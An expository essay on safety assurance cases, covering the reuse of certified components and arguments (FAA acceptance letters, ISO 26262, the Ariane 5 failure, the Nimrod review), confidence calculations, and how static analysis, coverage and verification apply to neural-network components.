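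There are often good reasons to accept the shared risk. Specialists can review one theory far more thoroughly than 20 separate teams can review their own arguments, so the 1% for the shared theory should be compared with a higher figure for the separate arguments. The teams' mistakes may not be independent either, since the teams may have learned from the same books. And when somebody finds an error in the theory, everyone who keeps a list of the theories used in their assurance cases can quickly find out whether they are affected.

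An assessor should be careful about treating a theory's popularity as evidence. If 19 other assessors accepted the theory because a respected group had reviewed it, their agreement adds almost nothing to that review. The theory's wide use would add more confidence if some of those assessors had checked it again, or if the systems relying on it had run for years without revealing any of the faults it rules out.

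### How prior confidence reduces testing

A failure-free run on its own gives only even odds that another run of the same length will also be failure-free. Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) is a way to calculate how much those odds improve when there was already good reason to think the system had no critical faults.

Let $p$ be the confidence, before testing, that the system has no fault that could cause a critical failure. Let $q$ be the chance that a system with such a fault fails on any one demand, such as an hour of operation. The chance of failure on a given demand is then $(1-p) \times q$.

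According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators in effect assumed that protection systems were faulty, so that $p = 0$, and demanded enough tests to show that $q$ was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence in the absence of faults, they could have reached the same chance of failure by showing that $q$ was below 1 in 100, which takes roughly a tenth as many tests.

The lifetime of an aircraft type is harder, because it involves so many demands. The chance of surviving $n$ of them is

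$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't change, because a system with no critical faults will never suffer a critical failure.

Nobody knows $q$, so CBI uses the least favourable value. If a fault caused frequent failures, testing would probably have revealed it, and if it almost never caused one, it would hardly matter. The worst fault causes failures rarely enough for testing to miss it but often enough for some to occur later. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that using a single worst value for $q$ never makes the prediction too optimistic, provided that $p$ is right.

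After $n$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $10n$ is

$$\frac{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{11n}}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the least favourable $q$ makes this about 96%. A system with that fault would have had a 78% chance of passing the tests, but only an 8% chance of surviving the next $10n$ hours. With $p = 0.5$, the result is only about 60%. Most of the result therefore comes from prior confidence, and testing adds a little to it.

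Even with a factor of ten, feasible tests can't provide assurance for the $10^9$ hours that a whole fleet might fly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that nobody needs that much assurance on the first day. The few aircraft delivered in the first year might fly $10^5$ hours in total, for which $10^4$ hours of testing would be enough. If that year passes without failures, it supports a prediction for the next year and a larger fleet, and so on, a process they call bootstrapping.

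Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence, but he points out that early users bear more risk. They agree, but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and then falls. Their reply is reasonable if $p$ is estimated honestly. It also requires future conditions to resemble past ones, so a major software update could make the earlier hours of operation much less informative.

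Good theories help by raising $p$, but each raises only part of it. The value of $p$ has to cover every kind of critical fault, including wrong requirements. An assessor who is 99% confident that a program has no run-time errors might still be only 70% confident that it has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that CBI needs $p$ above about 0.9 to give useful results, and admit that their earlier formulas for combining confidence struggle to reach this. They expect the final figure to come from people's overall judgement of the case. So the number on which the prediction depends most is also the one with the least calculation behind it. (The related idea of a "probability of perfection" applies to a simple monitor that guards a more complex system.)

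Bloomfield and Rushby note that if regulators approve ten aircraft types with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one of the ten to have critical faults. They also need some failure-free flying to be confident that even the faulty type won't crash. But if the doubt in all ten cases came mostly from one shared theory, the faults could occur mainly if that theory is wrong, and several types might then have them at once.

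### Are the numbers worth having?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proposals usually offered one example in which the answer looked plausible, and rarely included controlled experiments or checks against historical cases.

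Graydon and Holloway changed details of those examples and got implausible answers. In one, the argument was that a system was safe because its developers had dealt with every hazard on a list. Lowering confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. In another kind of example, one very weak subclaim hardly affected the result because 19 strong ones outweighed it.

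They also showed that the calculated confidence could depend on how the author divided the argument. Averaging two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% gives 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods use one number both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether every claim is true and every step valid, and calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Nobody would accept a side-claim with 0.01% confidence, so the hazard example would never reach the calculation. If it did, multiplying by the side-claim's confidence would give 0.009%. On the split subclaim, they argue that ten small test campaigns should each justify less confidence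 than one large one, so the assessor wouldn't give all ten 95%.

The reply deals well with the extreme examples but less well with moderate ones. Suppose 19 subclaims have 99% confidence and the twentieth has 60%. The average is 97%. The argument reaches the averaging step only if the assessor is willing to call a claim "true" at 60% confidence, and the method leaves that decision to her. Bloomfield and Rushby say that attaching numbers to claims will draw attention to weak ones that people have accepted as true. That is plausible, but only if the assessor reads the individual figures as well as the overall figure. The reply about split subclaims also assumes that people adjust their estimates sensibly. Researchers could test this but apparently haven't.

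Graydon and Holloway's complaint about evidence still applies. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report also relies on worked examples and doesn't compare calculated confidence with how real systems performed. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the probabilities in their model of testing were "plucked from the air". Practitioners seem to have doubts too, since they cite interviews in which people were sceptical that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

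Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion as a reason to express confidence in numbers rather than words, because officials disagreed beforehand about what a "fair chance" of success meant. They cite the Challenger disaster as a reason for caution about numbers, because managers trusted a reassuring risk estimate over engineers' specific worries about seals in cold weather. They now propose a modest role for the calculations, mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help most. This seems about right, since the test-campaign model was useful because it drew attention to the oracle, and it would have done so even if the probabilities were fairly inaccurate.

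Reused theories could eventually supply the missing evidence. One theory makes the same kind of prediction about many systems, so it can build up a track record, which an argument written for a single system cannot. For example, somebody could count how often users later found a run-time error in code that a sound analyser had cleared. About 300 varied, independent applications without such an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the method fails less than 1% of the time.

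## Pre-certified components and what happens when the context changes

Projects will want to reuse a subcase long before it has a track record, which takes years to build. Until then, somebody has to decide whether the subcase is good enough to rely on, on what grounds, and for how long. Several industries already make this decision about components, and their rules are probably the best guide to certifying a theory.

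### Methods, tools, components and arguments

An engineer who calls something "already certified" could mean that somebody accepted a method, a tool, a component or an argument. It helps to ask which, because each leaves the next project with different work.

| What somebody accepted | Example | What a new project can rely on | What it must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Abstract interpretation | The method misses no fault if its assumptions hold | The assumptions hold for this program |
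| Tool | One version of an analyser | The tool passed its tests in certain settings | The project uses that version and those settings |
| Component | An operating system for flight computers | The component meets its own requirements | Those requirements are the ones this aircraft needs |
| Argument | The static analysis subcase | The top claim follows if the side-claims hold | The side-claims hold |

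Different parties also accept methods, tools and components. Researchers establish a method through proofs and publication, and a standard may then allow projects to use it. Projects qualify tools for their own use. A government authority decides whether to accept aircraft components.

Varadarajan and colleagues suggest pre-certifying well-established theories for use in assurance arguments, along with criteria for applying them correctly, but no organisation seems to do this yet.

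### The FAA's acceptance letter

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out a detailed scheme for components in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular better known as AC 20-148. It covers software such as operating systems, libraries and communication protocols that one company writes and others build into their avionics. Before the circular, a supplier had to repeat the approval work for each new system, or trace its data back through an earlier approval and justify why the data were still valid. There was no procedure for passing accepted data directly from one company's project to another's. The scheme is voluntary. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although its text refers to DO-178B rather than DO-178C.

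The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after it has certified or authorised a product that contains the component, and it warns that this first project will probably need extra resources. The letter identifies the developer's assumptions, any known problems and the exact versions of the component's documents. A later project can use the component without a further FAA review of its data if the component is unchanged, the project stays within the letter's limits, and nobody has identified a new concern, such as one about safety or performance.

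For each DO-178B objective, the component's developer asks for full, partial or no credit. Full credit means the integrator, the company building the component into its system, has nothing left to do for that objective. If any work remains, the credit is only partial, even if the developer has fully specified that work. For an operating system, part of the list might look like this.

| Objective | Credit | Assumption | Work left for the integrator |
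|---|---|---|---|
| Source code complies with the low-level requirements | Full | Nobody edits the source code | None |
| Executable code is compatible with the target computer | Partial | The compiler and its options stay the same | Test on the new hardware; check timing and memory |
| High-level requirements comply with the system requirements | None | | All of it |

If an assumption fails, the integrator loses the credit that depended on it. For example, an integrator who switches compilers can't claim credit for an objective that assumed the old compiler.

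Much work remains even when every assumption holds. The FAA expects that the component's developer typically can't do the integration testing, analyse timing and memory use in the final system, or check how data pass between the component and the rest of the software. The developer will probably also be unable to trace the component's requirements to the aircraft's, because it doesn't know them. The acceptance letter emphasises that acceptance in one project is not approval in another.

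The circular sets no expiry date for the letter, but the letter can stop applying. It does not cover a changed version of the component, which must go through acceptance again as part of a project. The component may also lose its reusable status if the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition, for any system that contains it. The developer must therefore keep a list of the component's users, and users must report problems in service to the developer and the authority. New users must investigate those reports before they rely on the component.

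Most of these rules would suit a theory. An acceptance letter for a theory of static analysis could name the version the reviewers read, the programming languages and fault classes it covers, its side-claims, and the first system to use it. Requiring a real first use also seems wise, because specialists writing in the abstract can miss a condition that becomes obvious when someone tries to apply the theory.

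Settling who has the authority to accept a theory is harder. The FAA can decide for American aviation, but a nuclear regulator has no reason to follow its decision. Regulators could share the technical review of a theory, but each would probably still want to decide for itself whether to accept it.

### Parts designed for an assumed context

Carmakers buy microcontrollers and other parts that suppliers designed without knowing which cars would use them. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a plausible context and designs for it. For example, it might assume that the chip must report a memory fault within 10 milliseconds, and that something outside the chip will then put the car into a safe state.

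The supplier's design and test work carries over, along with the safety integrity level (a grade of rigour) the supplier worked to. The carmaker must then check every assumption against the real car. If the car can tolerate a delay of only five milliseconds, the carmaker must analyse the mismatch and, unless it is harmless, either the car or the chip must change.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar arrangement. A supplier that offers a component such as a pressure sensor as a "compliant item" must provide a safety manual with it. The manual describes what the sensor does, how it can fail and the restrictions on its use. It also states the sensor's "systematic capability", a rating from 1 to 4 of how well the supplier has guarded against design faults.

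A component's rating holds only if the user follows the manual, even if the component is certified. The integrator must also show that the complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve that shuts off the flow, reduces the risk enough. Commercial certification bodies often assess the supplier's claims, although the standard doesn't require a certificate.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how assurance cases could divide responsibility in the same way. A component's supplier argues that the component has certain safety properties under stated assumptions. The manufacturer uses the supplier's case to argue that a machine is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operating company has to argue that the machine is acceptably safe for its actual use.

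One example is a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. It may assume that its input data are free of particular errors, and the manufacturer can look for a matching guarantee in the assurance case for whatever supplies the data. But if the system detects people with an infrared camera, it also assumes that their body heat is visible through their clothes. No other component can guarantee that, so the operating company becomes responsible for it and may have to restrict what its workers wear.

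### Accepting a shared computer piece by piece

Aircraft functions used to have separate boxes of electronics. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions run as applications on a shared computing platform. Reassessing every application whenever one changed would be slow and expensive, so DO-297, the industry guidance for these systems, provides for incremental acceptance.

According to the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), acceptance means the authority acknowledges that a module, application or system complies with its own defined requirements. The developer gets a signed letter or stamped data sheet, which counts as credit towards certifying an aircraft. A project can then add an application without getting the existing ones accepted again.

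The arrangement depends on a "usage domain", the conditions an application has to respect when it uses the platform. The platform's supplier documents the shared services and how to use them, and each application's supplier shows that its application stays within the usage domain. The integrator still has to verify all the applications together, and then the installation in the aircraft. Suppose any application may use up to 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, and three applications from different suppliers each need 40. Each application respects the limit, but together they need 120 milliseconds. The suppliers can't be expected to notice this, because they may not know about one another.

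The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* lists the 2013 circular as guidance, although the FAA has also published a draft replacement for public comment. The European counterpart is EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)*.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reported the board of inquiry's findings. The software that failed had worked well on Ariane 4.

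Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measures how a rocket is oriented and how it is moving, had practically the same design as Ariane 4's. Ariane 5 had two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

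The alignment software calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value would cause an error and shut down the unit.

The developers knew that conversions could fail in this way. They had analysed the code and identified seven variables at risk. But they wanted to keep the computer's workload within 80% of its capacity, so they protected only four. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

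This was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias exceeded the limit and the back-up unit shut down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The alignment software would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

The developers' reasoning can be written as an argument step:

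$$(S \land L) \Rightarrow C.$$

- $C$ is the claim that converting the horizontal bias never causes an error in flight.
- $L$ is the subclaim that, on an Ariane 4 trajectory, the horizontal bias stays within the limit while the alignment software is running.
- $S$ is the side-claim that this rocket follows an Ariane 4 trajectory during that time.

$S$ was too obvious to need stating for Ariane 4, but it was false for Ariane 5, although $L$ was still true and the step was still valid. Even a careful review of the Ariane 4 argument could have confirmed its conclusion. The mistake was to rely on $C$ for a new rocket without discharging $S$.

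The original argument doesn't seem to have been very thorough either. The board found that, when the developers left the variable unprotected, nobody had fully understood what values it could take after lift-off. The argument would have been more reusable if it had relied on a numerical limit instead of a particular rocket, for example that the conversion is safe if horizontal velocity stays below $v$ for the first 40 seconds. The Ariane 5 team would then have had to compare their own rocket's velocity with $v$.

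Even a sound static analyser, given Ariane 4's range of velocities, could correctly have reported that the conversion was safe.

The project had several opportunities to discover that $S$ was false.

| Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|
| Specification of the reference system | The partners agreed to leave out Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Stated limits on the system's use | The specification didn't mention the limits that came from the way the developers had built the system |
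| Tests of the unit | Nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory |
| Simulations of the whole flight | Software models stood in for the real units |
| Design reviews | Reviewers didn't fully analyse the limits of the alignment software |

The project originally decided to include the real units in the flight simulations, which could have revealed the problem. It reversed this decision in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board thought the reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that the units' own qualification, or their use on Ariane 4, was enough to validate them.

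The rules in AC 20-148 might have helped, because the supplier would have had to list its assumptions and the integrator to validate them. The circular also contains a warning about functions that a later system doesn't need. But the integrator can only validate an assumption that somebody has written down. The board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of project documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Lions recommended searching all the flight software for implicit assumptions and giving the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

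### How safe components make an unsafe system

Both the failed conversion and the system's response to it contributed to the loss of Ariane 5. When the active unit detected the error, it reported a failure and shut down, as specified. The main computer interpreted the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that hadn't occurred. The engine nozzles swivelled to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

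The instruction to shut down made sense for a random hardware failure, because the back-up could take over. But both units had the same software error. The board suggested that the computers could instead have kept providing their best estimates.

System failures arise from unexpected interactions among components that are working as required, sometimes in combination with a component fault. The examples Bloomfield and Rushby give include Ariane 5, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. They note that the requirements themselves may be faulty.

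Separate assurance cases can easily miss such interactions. Suppose the case for the reference unit shows that if its assumptions $A_1$ hold, it provides the guarantee $G_1$. The case for the main computer likewise shows that $A_2$ implies $G_2$. An assessor who accepts both cases has

$$A_1 \Rightarrow G_1 \quad \text{and} \quad A_2 \Rightarrow G_2.$$

Neither case shows that $A_1$ or $A_2$ is true. Suppose $G_1$ is that the unit either sends correct flight data or reports a failure and stops, and $A_2$ is that anything arriving as flight data really is flight data. A unit that sends diagnostic data after a failure may satisfy $G_1$ while violating $A_2$. Even if both cases are correct, the integrator still has to notice that $G_1$ does not guarantee $A_2$.

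The assumptions may also depend on each other. The main computer steers safely if the reference unit gives it good data, and the unit gives good data if the rocket's motion stays within a certain range, which depends on the steering. Using each guarantee to justify the other would be circular. The integrator instead needs to show that both guarantees hold at launch and that neither component can be the first to break its guarantee.

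Sharing a computer creates further interactions between functions. The FAA's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* lists concerns such as faults that spread between functions, conflicts over shared resources, identical modules that contain the same design error, and a lack of assurance that independently verified parts will behave as intended once they run together. The main safety aim is to isolate the functions from one another as effectively as separate boxes would. Only someone who knows how the whole platform is configured can claim that it meets this aim.

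Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many system failures to drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. This seems a particular danger when a project assembles a case from ready-made subcases. Each subcase's boundary was drawn to suit its own subject, and nobody may be responsible for a hazard that falls between two subcases.

### Reuse, recheck or revise

Reusing subcases would have little point if every change after certification meant reassessing the whole case, but Ariane 5 shows the danger of examining only the parts that have changed. Under AC 20-148, a change to a component requires an impact analysis that traces the effects through requirements, code and tests, and covers timing, memory and data flow. The FAA gives rough warning signs, such as less than 10% of the available time to spare, or a need to redo more than half of the analysis of how components exchange data and control.

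*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger et al., 2025) analyses how a change affects the assurance case itself. It focuses on product lines, which are families of similar products with different features, and demonstrates its method on a family of medical devices. As an illustration, a manufacturer that offers 20 optional features on an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate, could in principle sell $2^{20}$ different pumps, or about a million. Nobody can write a separate assurance case for each.

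With their method, the manufacturer writes one case for the whole family and labels parts of it with the features they apply to. For example, a subclaim about hacking might carry the label "wireless". To get the case for one particular pump, a tool removes everything that doesn't apply to it. Murphy and colleagues call an analysis of the whole family "lifted". If $f$ is the ordinary analysis of one product, $f^{\uparrow}$ is the lifted version, and $\mathbf{x}|_c$ is the member of family $\mathbf{x}$ with the features $c$, then the two must agree for every permitted choice of features:

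$$f^{\uparrow}(\mathbf{x})|_c = f(\mathbf{x}|_c).$$

Analysing the family once must therefore give the same results as analysing a million pumps separately. But any weakness in the ordinary analysis will also affect the whole family.

After a change, the analysis identifies which parts of the case may have lost their support. People can reuse a part that is unaffected. They have to recheck one that may still be right, and revise one that is no longer right. One of Murphy and colleagues' examples is a claim that whenever a device raises an alarm, it eventually reaches a safe state. In formal notation, this is

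$$G(\text{Alarm} \Rightarrow F(\text{Safe})),$$

where $G$ means "always" and $F$ means "eventually". The argument uses a model checker, a tool that can explore every state of a model of the device. It has three subclaims. The table shows what might happen to them after two changes to the infusion pump.

| Subclaim | A new button silences the alarm for two minutes | Patients start using the pump at home |
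|---|---|---|
| The formula expresses the safety requirement correctly | Recheck whether a silenced pump counts as "safe" | Revise, because "eventually" may be too late without a nurse nearby |
| The model checker found no violation | Recheck by running it on the new model | Reuse |
| A successful result means there are no violations | Reuse | Reuse |

If the button is an optional feature, the whole argument still holds for pumps without it. The labels let a tool identify those pumps, which saves a lot of work.

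A tool is less likely to detect the effect of home use. The formula sets no time limit, so a pump that reached a safe state an hour after the alarm would satisfy it. That might be acceptable on a ward, where a nurse would step in sooner, but not for a patient living alone. The code and the model of the pump haven't changed, so a tool that follows links from changed items will find the problem only if the case records "a nurse is nearby" as an item and links it to the first subclaim.

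Ariane 5 reused alignment software from Ariane 4, and the reference system's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory. An automated analysis that relied on that specification would have found nothing to recheck.

Another of Murphy and colleagues' examples suggests how to make a change of context visible. It is a template for proving that something holds for every member of a set $U$. The author divides the set into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and proves it for each part. The argument is sound only if the parts cover the whole set:

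$$U \subseteq X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_n.$$

If $U$ were the set of trajectories the rocket might fly, and the parts covered only Ariane 4's trajectories, then adding Ariane 5's to $U$ would make this condition false. A tool could report the failure immediately. The team could keep the existing proofs, but would need a new one for the new trajectories. When they tried to write it, they would discover that the horizontal bias was too large.

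Murphy and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to verify their earlier work on building assurance cases for whole families of systems. This is strong evidence that the mathematics is right. Results on a real project would also depend on whether engineers recorded every important assumption and linked it to the right claims, which a proof about the method can't show.

### The risk of box-ticking

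Some critics worry that reuse will encourage people to fill in forms instead of thinking. If a template lists the claims to make and the evidence to attach, an author can complete it without learning much about her system.

The usual warning about treating safety cases as paperwork comes from the Nimrod Review of 2009. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, concluded that it had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe.

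The Nimrod team relied on an old conclusion about an aircraft that had changed. Engineers had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War, and the review identified that modification as one of the causes of the accident. The aircraft's thirty years of service included years before the modification, which provided no evidence about refuelling in the air. The team were not applying a separately reviewed theory, so this example doesn't show that reusing theories leads to box-ticking.

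Haddon-Cave also recommended that safety cases should be "home-grown". Outside specialists can still explain when static analysis works, while the people who know the aircraft establish whether those conditions hold. The advice would count more strongly against hiring consultants to fill in the template as well than against importing the argument itself.

A theory's preconditions and standing defeaters make known problems harder to overlook. Supporters of theories can argue that these also force authors to examine their own system, but an author can still address them without thinking. Earlier developers' recorded answers are useful, but a hurried author may copy them instead of examining the new system.

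Ariane's developers analysed the conversions and gave reasons for leaving some of them unprotected, and the project partners agreed to the decision at several contractual levels. However, they did not consider Ariane 5's trajectory.

It would help to write side-claims as questions that nobody can answer without looking at the new system. Someone familiar with Ariane 4 could easily have said yes to "Is the horizontal bias within the limit?", but they would have had to find Ariane 5's trajectory to answer "What is the highest horizontal bias on this trajectory, and where does the figure come from?"

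Some side-claims can't be written to require a number. The completeness of a hazard list, for example, depends heavily on the reviewers. Lions recommended bringing in people from outside the project and making sure they considered the substance of the arguments, not just whether somebody had done the checks. An assessor could also choose a few side-claims and ask the author to explain, without reading from the case, why they are true of this system.

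## Which standard theories hold for machine-learning components

The behaviour of a machine-learning component comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. In a self-driving car, for example, one might detect pedestrians in camera images. Much of the component is still ordinary software, so some theories written for conventional systems apply to part of it, and anyone using them in an assurance argument has to know which part.

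### The code and the learned function

Most of these components are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This C function computes one layer:

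```
void layer(float x[300], float w[300][300],
           float b[300], float y[300]) {
    for (int j = 0; j < 300; j++) {
        float s = b[j];
        for (int i = 0; i < 300; i++)
            s = s + w[j][i] * x[i];
        y[j] = (s > 0) ? s : 0;
    }
}
```

The weights `w` and offsets `b` come from training. With different numbers in those arrays, the same code could help recognise handwriting instead of pedestrians.

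An assurance case can therefore treat the code and the learned function separately. If $f$ is the mathematical function that the trained network defines, the case needs two subclaims:

- $C_1$: the deployed code computes $f$;
- $C_2$: $f$ detects pedestrians well enough for this car.

It also needs a side-claim that the car will supply the kind of images on which the evidence for $C_2$ is based.

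The static analysis subcase supports part of $C_1$ and works much as it did for the altitude function. The indices `i` and `j` never exceed 299, so the code stays inside its arrays. If every weight and offset is between −10 and 10 and every input is between 0 and 1, `s` stays between −3,010 and 3,010, well within the range of a floating-point number.

The assumption about the weights needs its own support, because the weights usually come from a separate file. Suppose a damaged file contains a NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. Then `s` also becomes NaN, the test `s > 0` is false, and the neuron outputs zero. The program doesn't crash, and zero is a normal output, so nobody may notice that part of the network has stopped working. Checking the weights when the program loads the file would enforce the assumption.

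Real machine-learning code has plenty of ordinary software faults. Khlaaf and Ryan (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran the industrial analysis tool Polyspace Bug Finder on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in images. An early prototype of a self-driving golf buggy had used YOLO for speed control. The tool reported memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights into the network. It also reported that two parts of a webcam demonstration might use the same stored image at once. If a similar fault corrupted the images in a real car, the network could miss objects or detect ones that weren't there.

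These results show that static analysis is useful for this code, but they don't complete the subcase because the tool is a bug-finder rather than a sound analyser. The same is true of CodeQL, which *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used to look for vulnerabilities in open-source driving software.

The effects of a fault in this code are also harder than usual to predict. If a conventional program reads the wrong element of an array, an engineer can often work out which calculation is affected. In a network, the effect depends on how sensitive the output is to that element, and this sensitivity may be negligible or large.

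Another problem is that much machine-learning software is written in Python, which is hard to analyse without running it because a variable can hold a number at one moment and text at the next. In 2020 Khlaaf and Ryan found almost no tools for analysing Python beyond simple style checkers, and suggested that organisations consider rewriting safety-critical code in a language that tools can verify. A project can train its network in Python and deploy it in C, but a fault in the Python may already have affected the weights. Analysing the C code will not reveal this, because $f$ itself is then wrong.

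Even code without bugs can run a function that misclassifies a pedestrian. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's software classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact and as "other" at 5.2 seconds. It then alternated between the two before changing to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. The software had detected her for several seconds but never established where she was heading.

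All of this can happen without a run-time error. The learned classifiers were only part of the failure, because the rules for combining data from the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor) made the changes worse. A static analysis subcase for the whole car could have been sound without addressing either problem.

### Full coverage from a single image

The theory of MC/DC also applies to the code. The layer function has three decisions: the two loop tests and `s > 0`. Each has only one condition, so MC/DC requires only that each decision be both true and false at some point during testing. The loop decisions meet this requirement whenever the loops run to completion. An ordinary image will make some of the 300 neurons positive and others not, so a single image can achieve complete MC/DC.

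This is still useful evidence about the code. If a programmer had left in a maintenance flag that switched the detector off, the coverage analysis could reveal it, just as for the warning horn. But if the training images had taught the network to ignore anyone in a yellow coat, that behaviour would be in the weights, and the code would have no branch for yellow coats that the coverage tool could mark as untested. Coverage would be complete even though the component had an unintended function.

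The theory assumes that a program's decisions are in its code, which hardly needed stating for conventional software. For the warning horn, each condition corresponded to something in the requirements, such as whether the landing gear was up. This assumption fails for machine-learning components. So does the theory's precondition that the requirements-based tests are complete, because nobody has a complete set of requirements for recognising pedestrians.

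Researchers have looked for a substitute that measures coverage of the network instead of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input. In its experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs covered all the code but no more than about a third of the neurons, so neuron coverage is at least harder to achieve. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted MC/DC itself. It treated neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision, then looked for pairs of inputs that showed one neuron affecting another.

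A coverage measure supports a useful claim only if higher coverage means better testing. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this for neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), using a method that generated test inputs to increase coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural-looking inputs and a bias towards particular outputs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between the structural coverage of a natural-image test set and the number of misclassified images in it.

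This isn't very surprising, because a layer of 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, yet a single input that activated every neuron would score 100%. A single neuron also doesn't usually correspond to anything in a requirement. Neuron coverage may still help people find failures, and *DeepXplore* found thousands by searching for inputs on which similar networks disagreed. But an assurance case can't yet use neuron coverage the way conventional cases use MC/DC, because nobody has a theory of what high coverage rules out.

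### Verifying a network

Neural-network verification is the closest counterpart to sound static analysis. The user gives a tool the network, a set of possible inputs and a property the outputs should have. The tool tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output with that property, or to find a counterexample.

The usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For an image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much each pixel may change, a classifier $f$ is locally robust at $x$ if, for every image $x'$,

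$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

Researchers became interested in this property after discovering adversarial examples, which are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but cause a network to give a different answer.

A very small network shows how the tools work and why they find the task hard:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

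Suppose $x_1$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. An interval analysis proceeds one step at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $y$, from the two ranges above | $1.3 - 0.7 = 0.6$ | $1.7 - 0.3 = 1.4$ |

Both totals are always positive, so ReLU changes neither. The formula simplifies to $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, and the exact range of $y$ is 0.8 to 1.2. As with `i` and `sum` in the altitude function, the intervals don't record how the two totals are related. To get 1.4, $x_1$ would have to be 1.1 in one total and 0.9 in the other.

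If the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.3, the interval analysis can't prove it, although it is true. One remedy is to split the inputs and analyse each part separately. Splitting $x_1$ at 1.0 gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3 for each half, which is just enough for the proof. Splitting $x_2$ at 0.5 gives 0.6 to 1.2 for one half and 0.8 to 1.4 for the other, so the proof still fails, and a tool can waste a lot of time on the wrong split like this.

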